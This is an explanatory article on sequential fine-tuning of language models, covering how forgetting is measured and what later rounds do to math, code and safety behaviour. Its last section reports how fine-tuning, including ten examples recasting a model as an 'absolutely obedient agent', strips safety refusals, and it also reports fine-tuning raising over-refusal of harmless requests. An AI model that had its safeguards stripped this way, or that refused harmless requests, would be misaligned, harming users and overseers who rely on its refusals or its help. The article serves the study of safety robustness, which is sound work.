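# Sequential fine-tuning of language models on code, math and safety data, and what later rounds do to earlier behaviour

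## What a fine-tuning round is and how forgetting is measured

Sequential fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further in several steps, each on a different dataset. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first pretrain the network on a large amount of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen datasets that shape how it responds. One dataset may contain programming problems, another math problems, and another harmful requests paired with refusals. These steps usually change the same weights, so training on math can alter how the model handles a dangerous request even if the math data contain no such requests. Researchers have to test whether the earlier behaviour survives, and they can reach different conclusions about the same model if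 they measure it differently.

### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a model fresh from pretraining, and it continues the text it is given. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked about the capital of France may carry on with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned assistant answers that it is Paris. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the early assistant InstructGPT, describes the same gap between two objectives, predicting the next token of a web page and doing what a user asks helpfully and safely.

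Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of that gap. Developers collect example prompts with the responses they want and train the model to produce those responses. InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. Tülu 3, a later open model, used about a million examples, most of them synthetic. Behaviour can change quickly. In a training exercise that accompanies *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small base model initially rambles and repeats its prompt, but after a few hundred updates it answers concisely and stops. A small amount of further training of a different kind might therefore remove behaviour learned this way.

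The objective is the one pretraining already uses, prediction of the next token, except that only the tokens of the response count. *Aegis* (2025), a paper on errors in multi-agent systems, contains the formula in full; in slightly adapted notation it is

$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $(x, y)$ is a prompt and its response, drawn from dataset $D$. The model gives the correct next token probability $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and the mask $m_t$ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for everything else. A response token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01. This loss is called cross-entropy, and training lowers it by changing the weights in small steps.

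### What a later round optimises

A round is one complete fine-tuning run on one dataset, starting from the weights that the previous run left. Suppose round A teaches math and ends with weights $\theta_A$. Round B, on code, begins there and repeats the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_B(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size, and the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_B$ is the direction in which the loss on the code data rises fastest. The math data appear nowhere in this rule. They determined the starting point, and apart from the small size and limited number of the steps, nothing keeps the weights near it.

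A first-order approximation gives the effect of one such step on the math loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_A(\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_B) - \mathcal{L}_A(\theta) \approx -\eta \,\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_A, \nabla \mathcal{L}_B \rangle$$

A step on code also lowers the math loss when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, making their inner product positive, and raises it when they point in opposing directions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, built a training method on this sign test. The method stores some examples from earlier tasks, checks each proposed update against them and corrects any that would raise an earlier loss. Forgetting is not inevitable under plain SFT, but plain SFT has no such check to prevent it.

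Developers can add protection against forgetting. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, when training the model of that name, sometimes mixed a small share of pretraining data into SFT or penalised the squared distance between the current weights and the pretrained ones. The penalty helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining. It would be poorly suited to preserving the effects of an earlier fine-tuning round, since it pulls the weights back towards a model that had not yet gone through that round. Replay, which means training on some earlier data during a later round, is a more direct way to preserve them.

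Joint training avoids the situation altogether. The developer shuffles the datasets together and fine-tunes once, so the loss is an average of $\mathcal{L}_A$ and $\mathcal{L}_B$, weighted by how much data each contributes, and an update that ruins math for the sake of code costs something. Sequential training takes one dataset after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared the two on 20 tasks, each a set of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle:

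| Passes over each task's data | Average accuracy, shuffled | Average accuracy, in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 53% |
| 2 | 87% | 49% |
| 5 | 89% | 43% |

More training helped the network trained on shuffled data and hurt the one trained on the tasks in order. The networks had only two hidden layers of 100 units and no pretraining, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about a language model with billions of weights.

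### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the network's weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the corrected matrix is $W + UV$, where $U$ has size $d \times r$, $V$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and a rank of 16, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries and the correction has about 131,000, less than 1% of that number. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly, but this guarantee covers only the frozen weights. If round B continues training the correction from round A, it can change what the model learned in round A.

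LoRA seems to reduce forgetting but also to lower final accuracy. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports five repeated runs on BERT, an older and much smaller model that classifies text and does not converse. Average forgetting across a sequence of classification tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned models finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. Presumably they had learned more and so had more to forget.

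*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in conversational models fine-tuned on a mixture of legal and general data. Raising the LoRA rank improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting elsewhere, and lowering it did the opposite. A low forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the model learned the new task.

### Who runs the rounds

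Some developers train on several domains together during general SFT. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a single SFT stage for an Nvidia model that covers math, code, science, safety and general chat, with reinforcement learning only afterwards. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training a preliminary model to help construct the data, then restarting from the pretrained weights with the full mixture.

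Others fine-tune in stages. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a general instruction round that included math, followed by a separate chat round, for the Slovene model GaMS3. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports four successive SFT steps for Evon, a model for Indian languages. The first step used about 12.5 million rows of data, mostly instruction following, math and code. The second used about 14.7 million, with larger shares of code, science and agentic data (examples of a model using tools to carry out tasks).

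*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes task training, which aims to improve a skill such as math or coding, from safety training, which aims to make responses less harmful. A developer may do the safety training before publishing a model's weights, and a third party who downloads them may then add a round of task training. The third party generally cannot choose joint training because the developer's original data are inaccessible. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to study forgetting. Released models therefore often receive safety training first and task training second, even if another order would work better.

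### Catastrophic forgetting and its measures

The name catastrophic forgetting dates from 1989 work by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that involve adding two. According to French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

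French also describes later experiments in which pretraining on a domain with regular structure made the interference disappear. Language has plenty of regular structure, so the 1989 result shows that interference can happen but is weak evidence that it will happen in a pretrained language model.

For two rounds, Ung and colleagues define forgetting as a difference in accuracy on task A:

$$\text{Forgetting}_A = \text{Acc}_A(\theta_A) - \text{Acc}_A(\theta_{AB})$$

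where $\theta_{AB}$ are the weights after round A and then round B. Relative forgetting divides this difference by $\text{Acc}_A(\theta_A)$. Backward transfer is the same change with the sign reversed, so it is negative when the model forgets and positive when the later round happens to help. For a sequence of $T$ rounds, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the average over all tasks but the last:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

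with $R_{j,i}$ the score on task $i$ after round $j$. An invented history of three rounds shows how the measures behave:

| | After the math round | After the code round | After the safety round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math test | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Code test | not measured | 50% | 47% |

The code round raised the math score by 6 points, so forgetting at that point is −6 points. After the final round, math is 6 points below its score after its own round. That is 10% of that score, so relative forgetting is 10%. Code has lost 3 points since its own round. Backward transfer is the average of the two changes, (−6 − 3)/2 = −4.5 points.

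Other formulas give different results for the same history. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) measures forgetting from each task's best earlier score, which gives (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5 points here. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes the most recent task in the average, although it has had no chance to decline, and would give (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3 points.

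Averages can also hide a large loss from a single round. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the baseline version of the model Qwen3 has an average backward transfer of −18.5 points, but one round on medical exam questions lowered its grade-school math score by 32.5 points.

Guessing also distorts multiple-choice scores. Luo and colleagues put BLOOMZ-7.1b, an open multilingual model, through five rounds of writing tasks such as simplifying text and composing headlines. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. That is a relative forgetting of 23%, but it understates the loss because blind guessing earns 25%. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) corrects for guessing by assuming that a model picks at random when it doesn't know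 the answer. It estimates the share of questions the model truly knows as $(ka - 1)/(k - 1)$, for accuracy $a$ and $k$ options. By that formula, BLOOMZ went from knowing about 11% of the answers to knowing under 1%. The paper also counts changes question by question, so that gains on some questions cannot cancel losses on others.

### Why safety needs two numbers

The usual score for safety training is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests the model complies with, so a lower ASR means a safer model. If a round of task training raises the ASR of a safety-trained model, the rise is the safety counterpart of forgetting.

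Evaluators need both ASR and the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, to see whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, and these figures are reversed for a model that complies with every request. Evaluators also need to read the responses, because fine-tuning that makes a model output nonsense also lowers its ASR.

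Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model refuse more often. Thede and colleagues found that models were less willing to attempt harmless but incomplete requests after SFT on the legal mixture, and increasingly refused them instead. Willingness fell by 17.5% in Llama models and 54.9% in Gemma models, relative to the same models before the round. Tracking only ASR would have missed this change.

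### The tests that recur

A handful of public tests supply most of the scores in studies of sequential fine-tuning.

- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school math word problems, and the score is the share of correct final answers.
- **HumanEval** asks for short Python functions and runs them against test cases; pass@1 is the share of problems that a single attempt solves.
- **MT-Bench** holds two-turn conversations with the model, which another language model then grades, usually from 1 to 10.
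- **HarmBench** is a collection of harmful requests, from which researchers compute an ASR or a refusal rate.
- **GPQA** contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, often in a smaller selection under the name GPQA-Diamond.

What a test measures depends on how it is scored. Thede and colleagues use GSM8K to measure math accuracy and to check whether the model is willing to answer harmless questions. They also use a version that requires a fixed output layout to check whether the model can keep to a format. A drop in the plain accuracy score could therefore come from worse math, more refusals or trouble keeping to a format.

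### What a falling score can hide

A model that scores lower on a math test after a round of fine-tuning on code may have lost the skill. It may instead still have the skill but fail to use it when given an ordinary prompt, or it may reach the right answer but write it in a form the grading script does not recognise.

Changes of format are the easiest to rule out, since a more tolerant answer-extraction script or an hour of reading transcripts can be enough. When Harmon and colleagues read outputs from models trained heavily on code reasoning, they found answers to multiple-choice questions embedded in Python code. Some models gave a number instead of the required option letter because the options themselves were numbers. In these cases, the measured forgetting depended heavily on how the answer was extracted.

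Lost access is harder to establish. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised for code through further pretraining followed instructions less well, but a few worked examples in the prompt partly restored this ability. This suggests that the knowledge was not gone. Jiang and colleagues studied the internal activity of several models and argue that forgetting happens mainly because a prompt activates the wrong function, while the old function stays largely intact. Some researchers call such recoverable losses "spurious forgetting".

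The idea has a precedent in work that French reviews, where networks that seemed to have forgotten the old material completely often relearned it very quickly, though later experiments found exceptions.

A model has probably lost the knowledge itself if tolerant grading, better prompts and brief retraining all fail to restore its score, though an untried prompt might still work. Steady scores on some tests can also hide losses elsewhere. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data and found that its scores on a general knowledge test and an instruction-following test rose by less than 1%, while its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

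A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests is unsafe to deploy, whether its refusal behaviour is lost or is still in the weights but inaccessible. The difference matters more for repairing the model, because an inaccessible behaviour may come back with far less training data than it took to teach.

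## Successive rounds on code, math and general instructions

The simplest way to learn what later rounds do is to keep the base model and datasets the same and change only how the training is arranged. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, using LLaMA, Meta's first family of open base models, at 7, 13 and 33 billion weights (7B, 13B and 33B). They used about 110,000 worked solutions to 7,500 grade-school math problems, 20,000 programming instructions with answers, and, as general data, 86,000 exchanges between people and ChatGPT or other chatbots. In each round, they trained the model on that round's data for three passes.

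They compared four arrangements:

- Joint training shuffled all three datasets together.
- Sequential training took code first, then math, then general data.
- Mixed sequential training began with one round on code and math together and ended with a round on general data.
- Dual-stage mixed fine-tuning (DMT) was the same, except that 1/256 of the code and math examples stayed in the general round.

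General data came last because the researchers considered general ability the most important. The table also includes models trained on a single dataset. GSM8K and HumanEval scores are percentages, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Training | GSM8K, 7B | HumanEval, 7B | MT-Bench, 7B | GSM8K, 33B | HumanEval, 33B | MT-Bench, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 11.1 | 10.4 | 5.88 | 26.1 | 24.3 | 6.63 |
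| Math only | 49.1 | 6.7 | 2.53 | 57.9 | 15.5 | 3.18 |
| Code only | 4.5 | 18.4 | 4.30 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 4.18 |
| Joint | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Sequential | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Mixed sequential | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| DMT | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

### Math suffered more than code

After the three rounds, the 7B model solved 31.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 49.1% for the model trained on math alone. That is a relative loss of 36%, and joint training avoided nearly all of it. The paper gives no scores from between the rounds, so the loss is measured against a separate model rather than the same model before the later rounds. The comparison still seems fair, because the 7B model reached 48.2% when the math round came last.

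The model trained on general data alone solved 11.1% of the problems, so the math data added 38 points more than the general data did. The sequential model kept about 20 of those 38 points, and at 33B it kept about 21 of 32. The general round therefore removed a large part of the gain from the math data but left more than half of it.

The code results are less clear. At 7B, HumanEval fell from 18.4% after code alone to 15.9% after the full sequence. At 13B, the sequential model scored 20.1%, higher than the code-only model, which scored 17.1% in the paper's main table and 18.4% in an appendix. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a three-point gap is about five problems, and neither the drop nor the rise means much. The 33B scores are weak evidence of retention because the code dataset had given hardly any measurable benefit for later rounds to erase: the code-only model scored 26.8%, the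 sequential model 24.8%, and the general-only model, which never saw the code dataset, 24.3%.

On MBPP, a larger set of simple Python problems, the 7B model scored 21.6% after training on code alone and 15.8% after the sequence, a relative loss of about 27%. So the 7B model did forget some code, but HumanEval was too small and too weakly related to the training data to show this reliably.

Joint training also had drawbacks. At 33B it preserved math performance, but it scored lower on HumanEval than the general-only model and had the lowest MT-Bench score of the four arrangements. Sequential training scored higher on both benchmarks, so a developer who cared mainly about conversation and code could reasonably have preferred it despite the forgetting.

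### The amount of data and its proportions

Joint training might hurt an ability because the mixture contains too much other data, or because the ability's own data make up too small a share of it. Dong and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart.

They first varied the size of each dataset on its own. The 7B model's math accuracy rose from 12.7% with 430 examples to 49.1% with the full 110,000, and it was still rising at that point. Conversational ability needed far less data. The MT-Bench score reached 5.1 with about 1,300 exchanges, and the remaining 85,000 added only 0.8.

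Mixing the datasets helped when data were scarce. With 1/256 of each dataset, the 33B model solved 36.5% of GSM8K after joint training and 29.2% after training on the math examples alone. With the full datasets, joint training scored slightly lower than math alone, 56.7% against 57.9%.

The next experiment tested proportions by holding one kind of data fixed and varying the other at 7B. Each ability depended mostly on the amount of its own data. With all the code and math data in the mixture, cutting the general data from 86,000 exchanges to 336 raised the share of math from 51% to 84%, but the GSM8K score rose only from 47.5% to 48.5%. Cutting the code and math data to 1/256 of its full size raised the general share from 40% to over 99%, and the MT-Bench grade rose only from 5.76 to 5.82.

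This is decent evidence that a developer doesn't need to balance a joint mixture carefully, at least for math and conversation. It says less about sequential training, where the mixture within a round may matter for a different reason. HumanEval scores also varied more than scores on the other two tests. Dong and colleagues suspect the general data caused this, because many of the chatbot exchanges contain code written in another style. When they removed the exchanges about code and math, leaving 63,000, joint training scored 17.7% on HumanEval instead of 14.6%, and GSM8K rose by 1.5 points. The HumanEval gain is again only five problems, but it fits the idea that data on the same subject in a different style interfere more than unrelated data do.

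### A few hundred reminders

Dual-stage mixed fine-tuning applies these findings. The model needs a lot of math data to learn math, so the first round contains all of it. A small amount of math and code does not seem to hurt conversation, so the last round can include a little of both as a form of replay. That round has 430 math examples and 78 code examples among 86,000 general ones, so math and code together make up about 0.6% of it.

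Including these reminder examples raised GSM8K accuracy from 32.6% to 41.9% at 7B and from 44.2% to 56.4% at 33B, where it came within two points of the model trained only on math. The conversation grade did not drop at either size. Different random selections of the reminders gave 41.3% to 42.0% at 7B, so the choice of examples made little difference.

An obvious suspicion is that the 430 math examples simply taught the model some math again. The ratio experiments happen to contain the right control for this, a base model trained on all the general data plus the same small share of code and math, without an earlier round:

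| GSM8K at 7B | General data only in the last round | General data plus 1/256 of code and math |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier round | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| Earlier round on code and math | 32.6% | 41.9% |

The reminders raised the score by about 5 points for a model that had never had the math round and by 9 points for one that had. Some of the 9-point gain may have come from new learning, but probably not all of it, so the earlier round probably left something in the weights that a few hundred examples could protect or bring back. Because the reminders were scattered through the last round, the experiment doesn't show which of the two they did.

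Increasing the share of code and math data kept to a quarter raised GSM8K at 7B to 48.4%, but the MT-Bench grade for conversation fell from 6.08 to 5.69, close to the result of joint training. HumanEval also fell, from 17.7% to 13.4%.

### The other five orders

All of these sequential results come from a single order, and the 13B and 33B models were never trained in another. At 7B, Dong and colleagues also ran the remaining five:

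| Order of rounds at 7B | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, math, general | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 |
| Math, code, general | 29.7 | 15.9 | 5.65 |
| Code, general, math | 48.2 | 9.8 | 4.70 |
| General, code, math | 48.2 | 7.9 | 4.59 |
| General, math, code | 37.6 | 15.9 | 3.79 |
| Math, general, code | 26.5 | 16.5 | 3.68 |

The model was always at or near its best on whatever it had learned last. Conversation did worst when the final round was code. Its grade of 3.7 to 3.8 was below the 4.3 of a model trained on code alone, so the general round had no lasting benefit on this test. The loss of math in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence that math is fragile, because math was not trained last. Other experiments are needed to determine whether order matters as much for other subjects, such as medicine.

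### Do larger models forget more?

In the main experiment, the relative loss on GSM8K shrank as model size increased, from 36% at 7B to 24% at 13B and 18% at 33B. Luo and colleagues reported the opposite trend. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, from 1.1B to 7.1B, on their five rounds of writing tasks, always in the same order, and then tested general abilities that the training had not covered.

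Their forgetting score is the relative drop from the original model, averaged over the five points at which a round ended. On MMLU it doubled from the smallest model to the largest. The scores behind it suggest a different reading:

| Size | MMLU, before and after | Reported forgetting on MMLU | Reading test, before and after | Reading ability kept, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2%, 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8%, 27.3% | 19% |
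| 1.7B | 28.7%, 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7%, 30.1% | 29% |
| 3B | 30.0%, 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3%, 31.4% | 27% |
| 7.1B | 33.1%, 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8%, 33.1% | 34% |

Models of every size ended at about 25% on MMLU, the level expected from random guessing. The smallest model started barely above that level and had almost no room to fall, so its low forgetting score reflects its poor initial performance. Luo and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

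Scores on the reading test, which also has four options per question, have more room to fall before reaching chance. The usual correction for guessing reverses the trend in those scores, with the smallest model keeping about a fifth of its reading ability and the largest about a third. The correction is crude and there are only four models, all from one family, but these results are poor support for the claim that larger models forget more.

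A model's earlier training may matter more than its size. Luo and colleagues ran the same five rounds on LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B after a round of 52,000 general instructions. LLaMA fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, down to the level of guessing, while Alpaca fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. The earlier general round apparently made the later, narrower rounds less destructive. Comparing BLOOM with its instruction-tuned version BLOOMZ gave the opposite result, but both ended near chance, which again limits how large a drop the test can show. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the writing tasks also helped LLaMA, whose score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 30% instead of 26.8%.

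### Counting losses question by question

Because of problems like these, Harmon and colleagues count individual questions. Their forgetting measure $F$ is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. Their backward transfer measure $BT$ is the share that went from wrong to right. $BT$ cannot be negative, unlike a change in average score.

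Lucky guesses produce some of these flips. If a model guesses at random whenever it does not know the answer, a test with $k$ options yields one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones, so with accuracy $a_{\text{pre}}$ before training, the share of lucky answers is $(1-a_{\text{pre}})/(k-1)$. Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers afterwards gives the losses to expect from luck, and the corrected measure subtracts them:

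$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{(1-a_{\text{pre}})(1-a_{\text{post}})}{k-1},\; 0\right)$$

The correction for backward transfer subtracts the same amount from $BT$. Take a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of the questions lost and 5% gained. The expected effect of luck is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%. Corrected forgetting is therefore 13% and corrected backward transfer 3%. (The paper's own illustration turns a raw loss of 10% at these accuracies into "about 6%", but the formula gives 8%.)

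The correction is probably too small. If a model knew 73.3% of the answers before training and 60% after it, learned nothing new, and guessed at the rest, its accuracy would average 80% before and 70% after. On average, it would lose 15% of the questions and gain 5%, as in the example, so the 3% of backward transfer would all be luck. The formula treats a lucky answer as no more likely to go wrong next time than any other answer, but the model does not know these answers and will usually miss them on a second try.

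So corrected values of a few percent are weak evidence of either learning or forgetting. But Harmon and colleagues found the same overall trends with a stricter measure, which counts only questions on which two runs of the same model agree, so the large differences between models are unlikely to come from guessing.

### What released models lose

With this measure, Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 combinations of a model and a training stage. Most were models that companies or open research groups had already released. The questions came from 12 public benchmarks, split into close to 100 smaller tests. The researchers call a loss of 10% to 20% of the questions moderate, a smaller loss low and a larger one high.

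| Model after the stage | Training in the stage | Questions lost | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | General instruction tuning | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | General instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| s1.1, 7B | A small set of reasoning examples | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | A large, mixed set of reasoning examples | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | A large set of code reasoning examples | 17.7% | 6.7% |
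| OpenMath2, 8B | A large set of math examples | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Most losses were small or moderate, and models often gained as many correct answers as they lost after general instruction tuning. Harmon and colleagues point out that many of those gains probably came from models following the question format better rather than from new knowledge. The exceptions at the bottom of the table had severe losses, including OpenMath2, which lost more than half of what its starting model had truly known.

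Counting losses and gains separately also reveals changes that are hidden in an average. Qwen2.5-Coder at 7B, which is Qwen2.5 after further pretraining on code, went from right to wrong on 7.6% of the questions and from wrong to right on 6.2%. Its average score fell by little more than a point, although about one answer in seven had changed. INTELLECT-2, which seems nearly unchanged by its reinforcement learning, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, so shifts of roughly that size can occur even when training has had very little effect.

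Losses were often largest in a category the paper calls culture, where Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% of the questions. That category consists of just two tests, one on judging sentences about sports and one on recommending films, so these losses don't establish that fine-tuning erases cultural knowledge.

The Qwen2.5 models come in matching sizes, which makes them a better test of the effect of size than BLOOMZ. In the table, each cell gives the corrected loss, the share of questions the model truly knew before the stage, and the first as a percentage of the second:

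| Training stage | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction tuning | 8.5 of 50.2 (17%) | 8.2 of 58.6 (14%) | 8.0 of 69.7 (11%) | 6.7 of 72.3 (9%) |
| Further pretraining on code | 6.8 of 50.9 (13%) | 7.6 of 60.4 (13%) | 8.0 of 71.8 (11%) | 6.4 of 74.6 (9%) |
| Instruction tuning of the code model | 13.0 of 48.2 (27%) | 10.9 of 57.6 (19%) | 8.9 of 66.2 (13%) | 8.4 of 72.2 (12%) |

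The raw losses from further pretraining on code show no steady trend with model size, but as a share of each model's prior knowledge, losses shrink with size in all three rows. Together with the LLaMA results, this is fairly good evidence that larger models in the same family retain more of their knowledge under similar training. A large model can still lose a lot in one round. Nemotron Code Reasoning lost 14.9% of the questions even at 14B, almost twice the loss from general instruction tuning in the 7B Qwen model.

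### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer who dislikes what a round has done can try to undo part of it by model merging, which means combining the weights of two or more models. In its simplest form, merging takes an average of the weights before and after the round:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

Averaging the models requires neither the earlier data nor further training, so it is attractive to someone who has only downloaded them. Harmon and colleagues tried it on three 7B models and found that it did not reliably help. An early version of OpenThinker improved slightly. Qwen2.5-Coder became worse than either of the models being averaged, and OpenThinker3 broke down altogether, often repeating words or numbers without reaching an answer.

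The size of the weight change may explain the difference. Training had changed OpenThinker's weights by 1.8% relative to the size of its starting weights, OpenThinker3's by just over 20% and Qwen2.5-Coder's by 87%. Averaging two models works only if the weights between them also produce a working model, which is more likely when the two are close together. If that is right, merging fails after the heaviest training. But three models are too few to establish this, and other researchers have had more success merging eight or more models at once.

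Models whose weights changed more did not always forget more. OpenThinker's weights changed less than a tenth as much as OpenThinker3's, but it forgot more of the questions, 12.6% against 8.4% in Harmon and colleagues' tables. Qwen2.5-Coder's weights changed the most, and it forgot the least, 7.6%.

### Why laboratory sequences forget more than released models

BLOOMZ lost nearly all of its measurable MMLU knowledge in five rounds, while most of the released models lost roughly a tenth or a fifth of theirs. Part of this gap between laboratory and released models exists only because the studies measure different things. Dong and colleagues tested a skill taught in an earlier fine-tuning round. Harmon and colleagues mostly tested knowledge from pretraining, which appears in many forms and contexts in the pretraining data. A released model could keep its general knowledge and still lose much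 of what one fine-tuning round taught it, so low forgetting in released models does not contradict the drop in math from 49.1% to 31.4%.

The writing-task experiment is a closer match, since it also tested general knowledge. The main difference seems to be the breadth of the data, because each of its rounds trained on a single kind of writing, while a typical instruction dataset covers many subjects and formats. Released models trained on narrow data, such as OpenMath2, also forget a lot. When Harmon and colleagues grouped the reasoning models by their data, those trained only on math or code generally lost more and gained less than those trained on a mixture. Grouping them by training method, supervised or reinforcement learning, showed no clear difference.

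The amount of data also matters, mainly when it is small. Models trained on only a few reasoning examples forgot little. Among those trained on large sets, the losses varied widely, and no single factor explained them. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because the models also differ in their starting points and many training details.

The testing method can also affect how much forgetting a study finds. Further pretraining on code appeared to cause far more forgetting when Harmon and colleagues tested with a plain chat prompt than when they included worked examples. Researchers who use only one fixed prompt can therefore mistake a change of format for lost knowledge.

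Selection presumably also makes released models look better than the average training run. A company can test a model before release and, if the scores have dropped, change the data and train again, whereas researchers who study forgetting report whatever their training sequence produces. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

A controlled experiment on recent models suggests that broad data and stronger models do not fully prevent the loss of earlier abilities. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4B to 80B parameters, for one pass over 60,000 examples, half of them general and half legal or medical. The losses went beyond factual knowledge and were greatest in default behaviour, consistency over several turns of a conversation, and robustness, for example to rephrased questions or other languages.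 The 80B Qwen model had a relative drop of 16.4% across languages, which they class as major (10% to 20%). A later round of preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, recovered some of the lost abilities.

Thede and colleagues also found no consistent effect of size. This does not necessarily conflict with the Qwen2.5 results, which cover knowledge in one model family, whereas the newer study covers many kinds of behaviour in three families. But it limits how far the reassuring findings generalise. Most of the evidence that released models forget little comes from multiple-choice questions about facts and reasoning, and a model can still answer those correctly after it has stopped refusing dangerous requests.

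## How safety training and task training affect each other

A chat model refuses dangerous requests largely because fine-tuning taught it to, so further fine-tuning might undo that behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this on two models with extensive safety training, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned each model for one pass over public datasets with no harmful purpose: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the attack success rates (ASRs) below count only responses graded 5.

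| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0%, 18.8% |

Every round of fine-tuning on harmless data raised the attack success rate (ASR), but by far less than a deliberate attack, in which fine-tuning on 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests raised it to 91.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% in Llama-2. With harmless data, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, so developers can probably avoid part of the loss by using lower learning rates and larger batches.

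Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training, or data in which every request gets a helpful answer may teach it to comply with everything. Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. They wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but gave the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent". Training on these alone raised the attack success rate from 0% to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2. Ten examples seem too few to make a model forget its safety training. But the test prompts also addressed the model by its new name, so the experiment does not closely resemble an ordinary round of training on code or math.

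### Refusals after reasoning training

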